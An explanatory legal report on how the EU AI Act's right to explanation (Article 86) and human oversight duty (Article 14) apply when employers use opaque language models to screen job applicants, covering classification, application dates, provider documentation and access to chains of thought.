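# The EU AI Act's right to explanation and human oversight duty when nobody can follow the AI's reasoning

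## What the two articles require, and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), published in July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, a scheme the European Commission proposed in 2021. It bans a handful of practices, imposes disclosure duties on systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other software alone. Its strictest requirements for AI in use apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, Parliament and the Council later made changes that included a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models GPT and Gemini, can do many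 different tasks.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its use may appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance), law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections. Most decisions about individual people that the Act treats as high-risk fall under Annex III.

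Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation made with the help of a high-risk AI system. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Both articles seem to assume that somebody understands the system well enough to explain its part in a decision or to step in when it goes wrong. That assumption is doubtful for large language models, because neither the organisation using the model nor the staff overseeing it can follow how it reached an answer.

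### Who is who

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, contains the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. The affected person is the individual about whom the deployer decides. This report uses "overseer" for the natural person (a human being, not a company) to whom the deployer assigns human oversight, because the Act has no short term for this role.

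For example, an employer might receive 1,000 job applications a month and use a general-purpose model to assess each one and recommend whom to advance to the next round. A recruiter then confirms or overrides each recommendation. The employer is the deployer, the applicant is the affected person and the recruiter is the overseer. The provider is the company that sells the hiring system under its own name, but the provider is harder to identify when the employer just uses a general-purpose product to assess CVs.

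The high-risk list in Annex III includes AI systems intended for recruitment or selection, such as those that filter applications and evaluate candidates (point 4(a)). The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in 2026. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that if a tool ranks applications for a personnel department, a manager's signature on the final hire does not lower the tool's risk level. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, classification under the draft depends on what the system is intended for, whether or not a human is involved. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an employer cannot also use that oversight to argue that a system is not high-risk.

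### Article 86: who can ask

A person has the right to an explanation only if they meet every condition in Article 86(1). The European Commission's *Article 86* reproduces the current text.

The right to explanation applies only if the deployer has taken a decision. In the example, the deployer is the employer. The recruiter acts for the employer, so a recommendation the recruiter confirms is the employer's decision. The employer must therefore explain it to the applicant, and referring the applicant to the software company does not satisfy this duty.

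The deployer must have taken that decision "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, other than those in point 2 of the annex, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. The article sets no threshold for how much the output must have counted. Recital 171, part of the explanatory preamble, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, which is narrower. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reads the right as covering systems that only advise as well as those that determine the decision, because the deployer has to explain the system's role, whatever that role was.

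On either reading, an applicant has a good claim if the recruiter rejected them by confirming the model's recommendation. The claim is weaker if the model recommended advancing the applicant and the recruiter overrode it. The recruiter had the output but decided against it, so it is hard to say that the decision was made on the basis of the output.

The decision must also produce legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. This wording comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and AlgoSoc expects courts to give it the same meaning in both laws. Losing a chance at a job should qualify. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment as an example of a significant effect, though it refers to recruitment without any human involvement.

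Finally, the person must consider that the effect has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc treats this condition as a filter that spares deployers from explaining trivial uses. That may have been the purpose, but the filter is weak because it depends on what the affected person thinks. The objective check is the condition about significant effects. A rejected applicant who believes that the employer discriminated against her does not have to prove it first, and she could hardly do so without the explanation.

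Two further paragraphs limit the right. Article 86(2) makes it subject to exceptions and restrictions in other EU law, or in national law that complies with EU law. Article 86(3) applies the right only where other EU law, chiefly the GDPR, does not already provide it.

### What the deployer owes

A person who meets the conditions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the deployer's procedure and of the "main elements" of the resulting decision. Explaining these two things are very different tasks for a deployer that cannot see inside its model.

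The system's role is a fact about the employer's own procedure. The employer might write to the applicant that a language model compared her application with the job description and recommended against advancing it, and that the recruiter saw this recommendation alongside her CV, could override it, and confirmed it. The employer can write that letter without knowing how the model works internally, but it needs decent records and must be honest about how long the recruiter spent on the application.

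The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. If the recruiter read the application and rejected it because the post requires a nursing licence and the applicant has none, the employer can state that ground. But if the recruiter just clicked "confirm" on the recommendation, the employer has no ground of its own to report, because whatever determined the decision happened inside the model. The employer can prompt the model to explain the recommendation and will get a fluent paragraph, but it may not describe what caused the recommendation.

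What the deployer must explain depends on what "main elements of the decision" means. The phrase could mean the grounds on which the employer is prepared to stand, whatever happened inside the machine, or the factors that in fact produced the result. The article does not settle which, and it sets no deadline, form or level of detail. "Main" at least implies that the deployer does not owe a complete causal account. Recital 171 weighs against too thin a reading, since under it the explanation should give affected persons a basis for exercising their rights. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that people often need the explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A list of grounds unrelated to the outcome would be a poor basis for either.

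*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a standard document, the explanation card, that would tell deployers in accessible terms how to understand explanations of a system's individual outputs. Providers would supply the cards under Article 13, which governs the information they must give to deployers, and a deployer could draw on them when answering the affected person. The cards would help an employer that lacks technical staff, but an explanation could still be wrong if the method behind it was unreliable.

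### How the right got into the Act

Article 86 was a late addition to the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal put duties on the companies that make and use AI but, as AlgoSoc recounts, gave no individual rights or remedies to the people affected. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission expressed confidence that testing before release, risk management and human oversight would limit erroneous and biased decisions. If these safeguards failed, it expected the Act's transparency and traceability requirements to make redress possible through existing legal routes.

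The right to explanation was in the text negotiated by Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which Parliament approved in March 2024. AlgoSoc notes that the right was introduced with little attention, while banned practices and generative AI drew more debate. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, lobbied for the right and counts the article among its successes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

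The Commission first cited human oversight as one reason affected persons would be safe without a right to explanation. The final Act gives them both, so a job applicant can still seek an explanation if the recruiter approved the AI's recommendation without scrutiny. But both protections can fail together, because a recruiter who cannot tell why the model rejected an applicant is badly placed to catch an error or explain the decision afterwards.

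### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* opens by requiring that high-risk systems be designed and developed, including with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This design duty falls on the provider.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These are the risks that arise when the system is used for its intended purpose or misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The aim applies especially to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. For the employer, one such risk might be that a model that passed its tests still marks down applicants with an unusual career history.

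Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. It allows two types of measure, which can be used alone or together. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that withholds the recommendation until the recruiter has recorded a view. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every tenth rejection.

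Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

(a) The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. This is general knowledge of the system. A recruiter could know that the model is weak on foreign qualifications without knowing why it rejected a particular applicant.

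(b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a machine's output. The Act singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as the employer's system does. Point (b) mentions only awareness, and a recruiter can know that people defer to machines and still do so.

Point (c) requires that the person overseeing the system be enabled to correctly interpret its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. If the model returns a score of 62, the recruiter has to know what 62 means and how far to trust it. It is much less clear whether "interpret" also covers knowing what produced the score. The word "available" can support the argument that a provider owes no better tools than the field currently has. An equally possible reply is that if no good tools exist for a model, nobody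 can correctly interpret its output.

(d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.

(e) Intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, through a stop button or something similar.

Points (d) and (e) of Article 14 give the overseer powers, which a provider can supply with a few lines of interface code. Points (a) to (c) concern the knowledge needed to use those powers well. Without it, a recruiter could reverse any recommendation but would have no grounds for choosing which. None of the five points expressly requires the overseer to follow the system's reasoning from application to recommendation. A reader would have to infer that requirement from "correctly interpret" or from "effectively" in the article's first paragraph.

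The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" governs all five abilities, so what the provider must enable varies with the risk and the setting. A stop button, for example, matters more for a system that acts by itself than for one that hands a list to a recruiter. But it seems too generous to let a provider omit an ability altogether because it is out of reach with a large language model. The phrase appears only in paragraph 4. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it has no such qualifier. A provider that limits the five abilities so much that oversight no longer works therefore still breaches paragraph 1.

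Article 14(5) is much more exact about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. No comparable rule exists for hiring, so one recruiter is enough, and the article sets no minimum time per application.

### The deployer's side: Article 26(2)

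A provider can build a system that people are able to oversee, but the deployer is responsible for choosing who oversees it. Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Authority is the easiest of these to test. A recruiter who must justify every override to a manager, but never a confirmation, has less authority than their formal role implies. Support presumably includes time. Reviewing 1,000 applications a month at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, roughly half of one full-time post. At thirty seconds each, it takes a little over eight hours, but a reviewer could probably check very little in thirty seconds.

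The competence requirement is troublesome because it is unclear what the person must be competent at. An experienced recruiter knows what a good application looks like but may not know how a language model goes wrong. The 2026 amendments softened the Act's separate provision on AI literacy, Article 4, so that providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26(2) is stricter, because it makes competence a condition for giving somebody the job, but it contains no test of results. An employer could appoint a trained, senior, well-supported recruiter who misses most of the model's mistakes and still not be clearly in breach of Article 26(2) as worded.

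### When the duties begin

The Act applies in stages, and the European Union changed the schedule in July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

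| Provision | Place in the Act | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), classification as high-risk | Chapter III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, duties of deployers | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, right to explanation | Chapter IX, Section 4 | 2 August 2026 under the general rule; unsettled |

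Articles 14 and 26 apply to new high-risk systems from the new date, but Article 111(2) gives existing systems a grace period. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before that date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The preamble extends this to every later unit of the same type and model, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies afterwards. The grace period ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for private employers. The Act does not settle whether replacing the model in a system built on a language model counts as a significant change of design, which would end the grace period for that system. It probably should count, given how much of the system's behaviour comes from the model.

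The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Under a literal reading of the amended Article 113, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and no exception covers it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* does not mention Article 86 but supports this reading, since it describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III and warns that other obligations relevant to high-risk systems continue. *Article 86* on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives August 2026 as the start date, but it did so before the amendments, so it is weak evidence of their effect.

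Article 86 may have to wait until December 2027. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), the rule that makes a listed system high-risk, does not apply until then. Annex III already lists hiring, but being listed does not settle whether a system is high-risk, because Article 6 also excludes some listed systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates the duty to report serious incidents from December 2027 for Annex III systems. That duty, in Article 73, is in Chapter IX, as is Article 86. If one Chapter IX provision on high-risk systems has to wait for the classification rules, Article 86 may have to wait too. The bank does not discuss Article 86, and its view would not bind a court.

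Article 111(2) gives a deployer a second and perhaps better argument. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers, and every system now in service was already in use before December 2027. Read literally, the grace period therefore exempts the employer from the whole Act, including Article 86, except for the banned practices. But this reading is too broad, because it would also exempt existing high-risk systems from the chatbot disclosure duties that began in August 2026, while less risky chatbots would still be bound by them. White & Case treat those duties as continuing for high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) describes the grace period more narrowly, as generally exempting existing systems from "the high-risk obligations" unless their design changes. That avoids the odd result but leaves open whether the duty to explain is one of those obligations.

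An applicant whom the employer turns down in December 2026 can therefore cite Article 86, but the employer has reasonable grounds for refusing to answer. She may not even know that an AI system helped decide her case, because the duty to tell her, in Article 26(11), applies only from December 2027. Until a court or an amendment settles when Article 86 starts to apply, data protection law, where it applies, is the safer basis for her request.

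## How a general-purpose system becomes high-risk, and what its deployer is told

An employer that wants a language model to assess job applications can buy a product made for hiring, paste the CVs into a general-purpose assistant, or build its own tool on a model it rents. The recruiter might see a similar recommendation in each case, but the employer's legal position and the information it can demand about the system differ.

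A general-purpose AI model is the trained network itself. Under recital 97 of the Act, it becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI system is a product that runs on such a model and can itself serve many purposes, as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot do. A hiring product may run on the same model, but its vendor sells it only for hiring. The high-risk classification applies to systems, and the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, so a company that only makes the model is not the provider of the hiring system.

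A product sold to rank job applicants is clearly a recruitment system, but a general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because recruitment is only one of its many possible uses.

### When a broad product counts as a hiring tool

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission proposed a rule for systems with many purposes in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. This would apply particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

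Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote that use. If a provider's terms forbid using its AI assistant for hiring decisions, but its website describes a personnel department that screened 500 CVs with it in an afternoon, the assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12. The provider would have a much stronger case that the assistant is not high-risk if it removed the example and repeated the exclusion in its manual, contracts and sales material, because under the draft, limits should be clear, concrete and coherent across all of them. The draft does not settle whether the provider must also make the assistant refuse such requests.

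Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this a "very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, which could cover both providers and deployers of chatbots. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. DLA Piper thinks this presumption may set a high bar, because many vendors advertise their assistants for personnel work, recruitment and public sector decisions.

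A vendor could object that the Commission has confused two of the Act's definitions. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, but in paragraph 12 the Commission uses foreseeability to bring a use inside it. The objection is weak for a vendor that markets to personnel departments, because it has stated the use itself, but stronger for one that has never mentioned hiring. The Commission also does not always treat capability alone as enough to make a system high-risk. In a footnote on recruitment, it accepts that a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory select a self-employed bidder.

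### When the employer becomes the provider

DLA Piper instead argues that the user decides what a multi-purpose system is for, so the user defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which ties the intended purpose to what the provider intends. But Article 25(1)(c), which expressly covers general-purpose systems, can also give the user those duties. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that it becomes high-risk, counts as its provider.

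The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) describes two ways an employer can become the provider of a high-risk system: using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, and creating an agent (software that carries out a series of steps by itself) to sift CVs. The employer would then need risk management, technical documentation, an assessment that the system conforms to the Act, a CE mark and an entry in the EU database. The blog warns that compiling all this is harder after development, and advises companies to adopt policies, and preferably technical controls, to stop staff from accidentally making them providers.

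Whether the employer becomes the provider depends largely on the vendor's marketing. If hiring is among the assistant's intended purposes under paragraph 12, an employer that uses it for hiring has not changed its purpose and remains a deployer. If the vendor has effectively excluded hiring, that use changes the purpose and makes the employer the provider. DLA Piper concludes that the draft "largely" confirms that the burden falls on whoever directs the high-risk use. That seems too strong, since paragraph 12 puts much of the burden for a broadly marketed assistant on its vendor.

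It can also be unclear whether the employer is a deployer or a provider. A vendor classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities, and may wrongly believe that its exclusion keeps the system from being high-risk. Until an authority corrects the vendor, the employer has a system that is legally high-risk but comes with none of the documents the Act requires. Article 25(1)(c) does not specify who must have classified the system, so the employer could arguably have either role.

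In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union rewrote Article 25(2) to require the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores a clear exclusion therefore takes on all the provider's duties without this help. That may be fair to the employer, but it is unfair to the rejected applicant, who has to get her explanation from an organisation that knows very little about the system.

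| What the employer uses | Employer's role | Who owes it information under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Product sold for hiring | Deployer | The vendor, under Article 13 |
| Assistant marketed broadly, without consistent limits | Deployer, if paragraph 12 of the draft is right | The vendor, under Article 13 |
| Assistant whose vendor clearly excluded high-risk uses | Provider and deployer | Nobody under Article 25(2); possibly the vendor under Article 25(4) |
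| Its own tool, built on a rented model | Provider and deployer | The model's maker, under Articles 53(1)(b) and 25(4) |

### Why a human in the loop makes no difference

Human review does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons in paragraph 70 that review cannot change what the system is for. Article 6(3) does let a provider exempt a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The recruiter's part in the process may help to show that one of these grounds applies, but requiring human review is not enough on its own.

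The employer's model meets none of the exemption's conditions. It makes its recommendation before the recruiter has decided, so it is not improving finished work or looking for patterns in past decisions. It evaluates people, which is more than a procedural task. Its work is not preparatory either, because the European Commission treats a specific recommendation on an individual case as playing a decisive role. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work. A model that assesses from a CV how well somebody would do a job is profiling them on almost any reading of that definition.

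An employer can avoid the high-risk classification by limiting the software to narrower tasks. The draft exempts tools that organise CVs into a searchable database, check a bar membership number against the official register, or schedule interviews. Article 86 would not apply to these tools, but applicants would need it less because a recruiter still has to assess them, and the employer can ask the recruiter for reasons. Splitting a hiring model into several harmless-looking modules would not avoid the classification if their joint outputs materially influence the decision, because the Commission would assess them as one system. It applies the same principle to agents that act together.

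In the European Commission's examples, human reviewers may defer to the AI system. Employment agency caseworkers may rely heavily on its rankings to get through large volumes of applications. In background checks, human review is formally part of the process, yet the system's output heavily influences who advances. These examples do not undermine the oversight duty in Article 14, which is partly meant to counter such deference, but they suggest that the Commission expects little from review that is only a formality.

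The draft may also help an applicant who invokes Article 86. For decisions about existing workers, the Commission reads "intended to be used to make decisions" as covering cases where a human formally decides but relies significantly on the output. If a court read Article 86 the same way, a recruiter's decision that merely confirmed the system's recommendation would count as taken "on the basis of the output".

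### The guidance that is still missing

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects in *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy, said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December.

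The European Commission also promised separate guidelines on Article 25, but these had not appeared by early December either. They should explain when a customer becomes a provider, and perhaps whether writing a prompt is enough. Further guidelines, which Hogan Lovells expected later, are to cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Those would be the natural place to explain how much a provider must disclose about a system that runs on a language model.

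Technical standards do not yet fill the gap. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

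### Systems already on the market

The exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2) ends when a system's design changes significantly. For a hiring tool that runs on a language model, the most likely major change is a new model, so how long the exemption lasts depends on whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. The Commission's May draft gives the exemption's cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the July amendments moved that date.

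Recital 177 of the Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines the latter as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment in which its provider could have planned for a change. If the intended purpose stays the same, the remaining test is whether the change affects compliance.

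A new model can change how accurate the system is, how it treats different groups of applicants, and what a recruiter needs to know to interpret its output, all of which the high-risk requirements cover. Recital 128 gives new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and replacing the model that produces every recommendation looks at least as serious.

The vendor could reply that its design consists of the prompts, the scoring scheme and the interface, and that the model is a replaceable part, like a server. It could test this by running the old and new models on the same 1,000 past applications. If they disagreed on 100 of them, it would be hard to keep comparing the model to a server. The argument is stronger for a small update to the same model, but the Act does not distinguish between a small update and a replacement. DLA Piper, writing about financial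 firms, asks for clarity on modifications that bring previously out-of-scope systems under the high-risk rules.

If a new model does count, many exemptions will be short. Model makers withdraw old versions from their services, so a vendor that rents its model will eventually have to replace it. But a vendor that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own machines can leave it unchanged for years. Private employers, whose exemption has no end date, therefore have a perverse incentive to keep an old and possibly worse model.

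### What the model's maker passes on

Where the employer buys a hiring product from a vendor that rents its model, information about the model must pass from the maker to the vendor and then to the employer. For the first step, Article 53(1)(b) requires the maker to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act.

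Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. These items help an engineer connect the model to a product, but none would show the vendor why the model recommended against a particular applicant. The duty does not override trade secret protection, and Article 53(2) exempts most free and open-source models from the duty, though their users can at least inspect the model themselves.

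The maker must give this documentation to companies that build systems. An employer that only deploys a system has no right to it and depends on what its vendor passes on.

Article 25(4) could give the vendor more, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. Under the European Union's amended text, these suppliers explicitly include suppliers of AI models, and the agreement is meant to let the provider "fully comply" with its obligations. A vendor could use this requirement to ask for test results on job applications, or for notice before the model changes. But the agreement must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a model's maker can refuse to promise a reliable account of each output if nobody in the field can produce one. A small vendor will also have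 little bargaining power against a large laboratory.

### What the provider owes the deployer

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* includes instructions for deployers in its list, for employers, of the duties that high-risk status brings. This duty is in Article 13, whose first paragraph requires the system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The rest of the article mainly covers the instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct and clear.

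For the hiring system, the instructions would have to give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider has tested, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including any technical measures that help people interpret the output, and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. A recruiter who read in the instructions that the model is less accurate on foreign qualifications would know which recommendations to check more carefully.

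The part of Article 13 closest to individual explanations is paragraph 3(b)(iv), which requires the provider to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such capability could argue that this item does not apply and omit it. The better reading is that the provider must still enable deployers to interpret the output under Article 13(1), which contains no "where applicable". But "interpret" is as uncertain there as it is in Article 14. The provider can argue that an employer interprets a recommendation well enough if it knows what the recommendation means and how often it is wrong.

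Article 13 therefore mostly gives the employer information about the system in general, whereas a person who invokes Article 86 asks about one decision. A vendor can supply every specific item required in the instructions and still leave the employer unable to tell an applicant what counted against her.

### Whether customers see the chain of thought

The closest thing to a record of how a language model reached a particular recommendation is its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. In 2025, the largest American laboratories did not normally give employers or vendors the full text. Even the full text might not accurately reflect what caused the answer.

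According to OpenAI's developer guide, customers could not see the raw reasoning of its reasoning models but could request a summary. Google's Gemini documentation also described "thought summaries". For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic returned a summary written by a different model and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. It had supplied the full text with the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so access can change from one release to the next. The Chinese developer DeepSeek returned the full text from its reasoning model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save the full reasoning text.

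When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought. Annex XII does not list chains of thought, so a maker can meet the minimum without disclosing them, and it could invoke trade secrets if a vendor asked for more. A vendor might demand access under Article 25(4), arguing that it cannot otherwise make its own system transparent. The maker would probably answer that the industry normally supplies summaries.

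The employer may not receive even the summary. The employer will see it only if the vendor requests it, stores it and shows it to them, and no provision expressly requires the vendor to do any of this. The summary itself is one model's condensed version of another model's text.

### What is in the file when the applicant writes

Suppose the employer bought a finished hiring product, the high-risk duties already apply, and a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. The employer should have her application, the job description, the vendor's instructions, the model's recommendation with any accompanying text, and a record that the recruiter confirmed the result. Under Article 26(6), it must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, so far as they are under its control. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so the logs may have been deleted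 if an applicant asks in the eighth month.

With this file, the employer can describe the system's role, quote its tested accuracy, and give the recruiter's reasons if the recruiter wrote any down. The employer does not have the full chain of thought unless its vendor runs an open model or has negotiated access, and it has no information about what happened inside the model as it processed the applicant's CV. The vendor may not be able to add much, since it usually rents the model and sees little more than the employer does.

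In December 2026 the file could contain even less, because Articles 13 and 26 do not yet apply and the employer has only what its contract provides. Data Protection Report advises deployers to negotiate protections now in contracts that may run past December 2027. An employer could negotiate for stored reasoning summaries, longer retention of logs and continued access to the model version used for each decision.

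With continued access, the employer could run the application again with one detail altered, such as a two-year career gap filled in, and see whether the recommendation changes. The employer would have to repeat the test several times, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the test will show how the new model treats career gaps, which may not be how the old one treated hers.

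## The view that both duties can be met without following the model's reasoning

When a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the employer can describe its own procedure but not what happened inside the model. On one view of the law, the employer does not have to explain what happened inside the model. Article 86 requires the employer to give the grounds for its decision, and Article 14 requires that people can keep the system under control. Neither requires anyone to retrace how a language model got from a CV to a recommendation. Supporters of this view mostly defend one part of it, and several would reject the rest.

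### The argument from the wording

Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it treats the employer's decision as separate from the model's output. It gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the main elements "of the decision taken". Legislators could have written "output" again if they had wanted employers to explain it. The employer must also explain the system's role, but it can do that from its records.

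Even Simona Demková of Leiden Law School, who criticises the article, reads it this way. In a 2024 post on the legal blog MediaLaws, she imagines an officer who refuses somebody a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visitors who do not need a visa. She asks whether the officer could just report the search and add that somebody verified the result manually. She answers "Most likely, yes," so she considers the right nearly ineffective.

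Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, uses Polish administrative law to help define "main elements". Under Poland's Code of Administrative Procedure, an official decision must include its legal basis, its outcome, and the factual and legal reasons for it. The factual reasons cover which facts the authority accepted, on what evidence, and why it rejected other evidence. An official can supply all of this without describing a thought process. However, Nizioł lists the black box problem among the obstacles to the right, because it can stop a deployer from identifying the considerations behind a decision. Stanciu (2025), in slides for a German conference, lists as an open question whether the deployer must disclose the main factors behind the output.

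The wording of Article 14 supports this view, because none of the five abilities in the European Commission's text expressly includes following the system's reasoning. A doctor can interpret a blood test without following the chemistry if she knows what a high reading means, how often the test is wrong and when to order another. A recruiter could interpret a score of 62 in the same way if the provider told her that experienced recruiters had judged 30% of past applicants with similar scores suitable.

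The Act's rules on what information model makers must give the providers of high-risk systems also support this view, because they would be odd if no high-risk system could lawfully run on a large language model.

Two papers reached similar conclusions from drafts of the Act. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argued that the Act neither requires explainable AI techniques nor bans black-box systems, and relies on documentation and human oversight instead. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) found no duty to make data processing entirely traceable, and warned that such a duty would keep deep neural networks out of high-risk uses such as healthcare. Both papers predate Article 86, so they support the view only on transparency and oversight.

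This view is hardest to reconcile with the words "correctly interpret" in Article 14(4)(c). *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) concluded from the 2021 proposal that this wording may indirectly require explanations of individual outputs, since overseers have to evaluate them. The proposal referred "in particular" to the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools. The final text mentions only the tools, and introduces them with "for example". This change gives providers more room to argue that error rates and worked examples are enough, but it also removes the reference to the system's characteristics, which they could have cited to excuse an inherently opaque system.

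Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reject the narrow reading of Article 86. Their table of legal requirements lists faithfulness as a requirement for explanations under that article, meaning that an explanation must accurately represent the model's behaviour, even when that behaviour is unfair. They do not require it to cover the model's full rationale. Article 86 does not use the word "faithful", and they infer the requirement partly from the Act's objectives. The wording therefore favours the narrow reading, and the case against it depends on the purpose of the right.

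### Górski's case for justification

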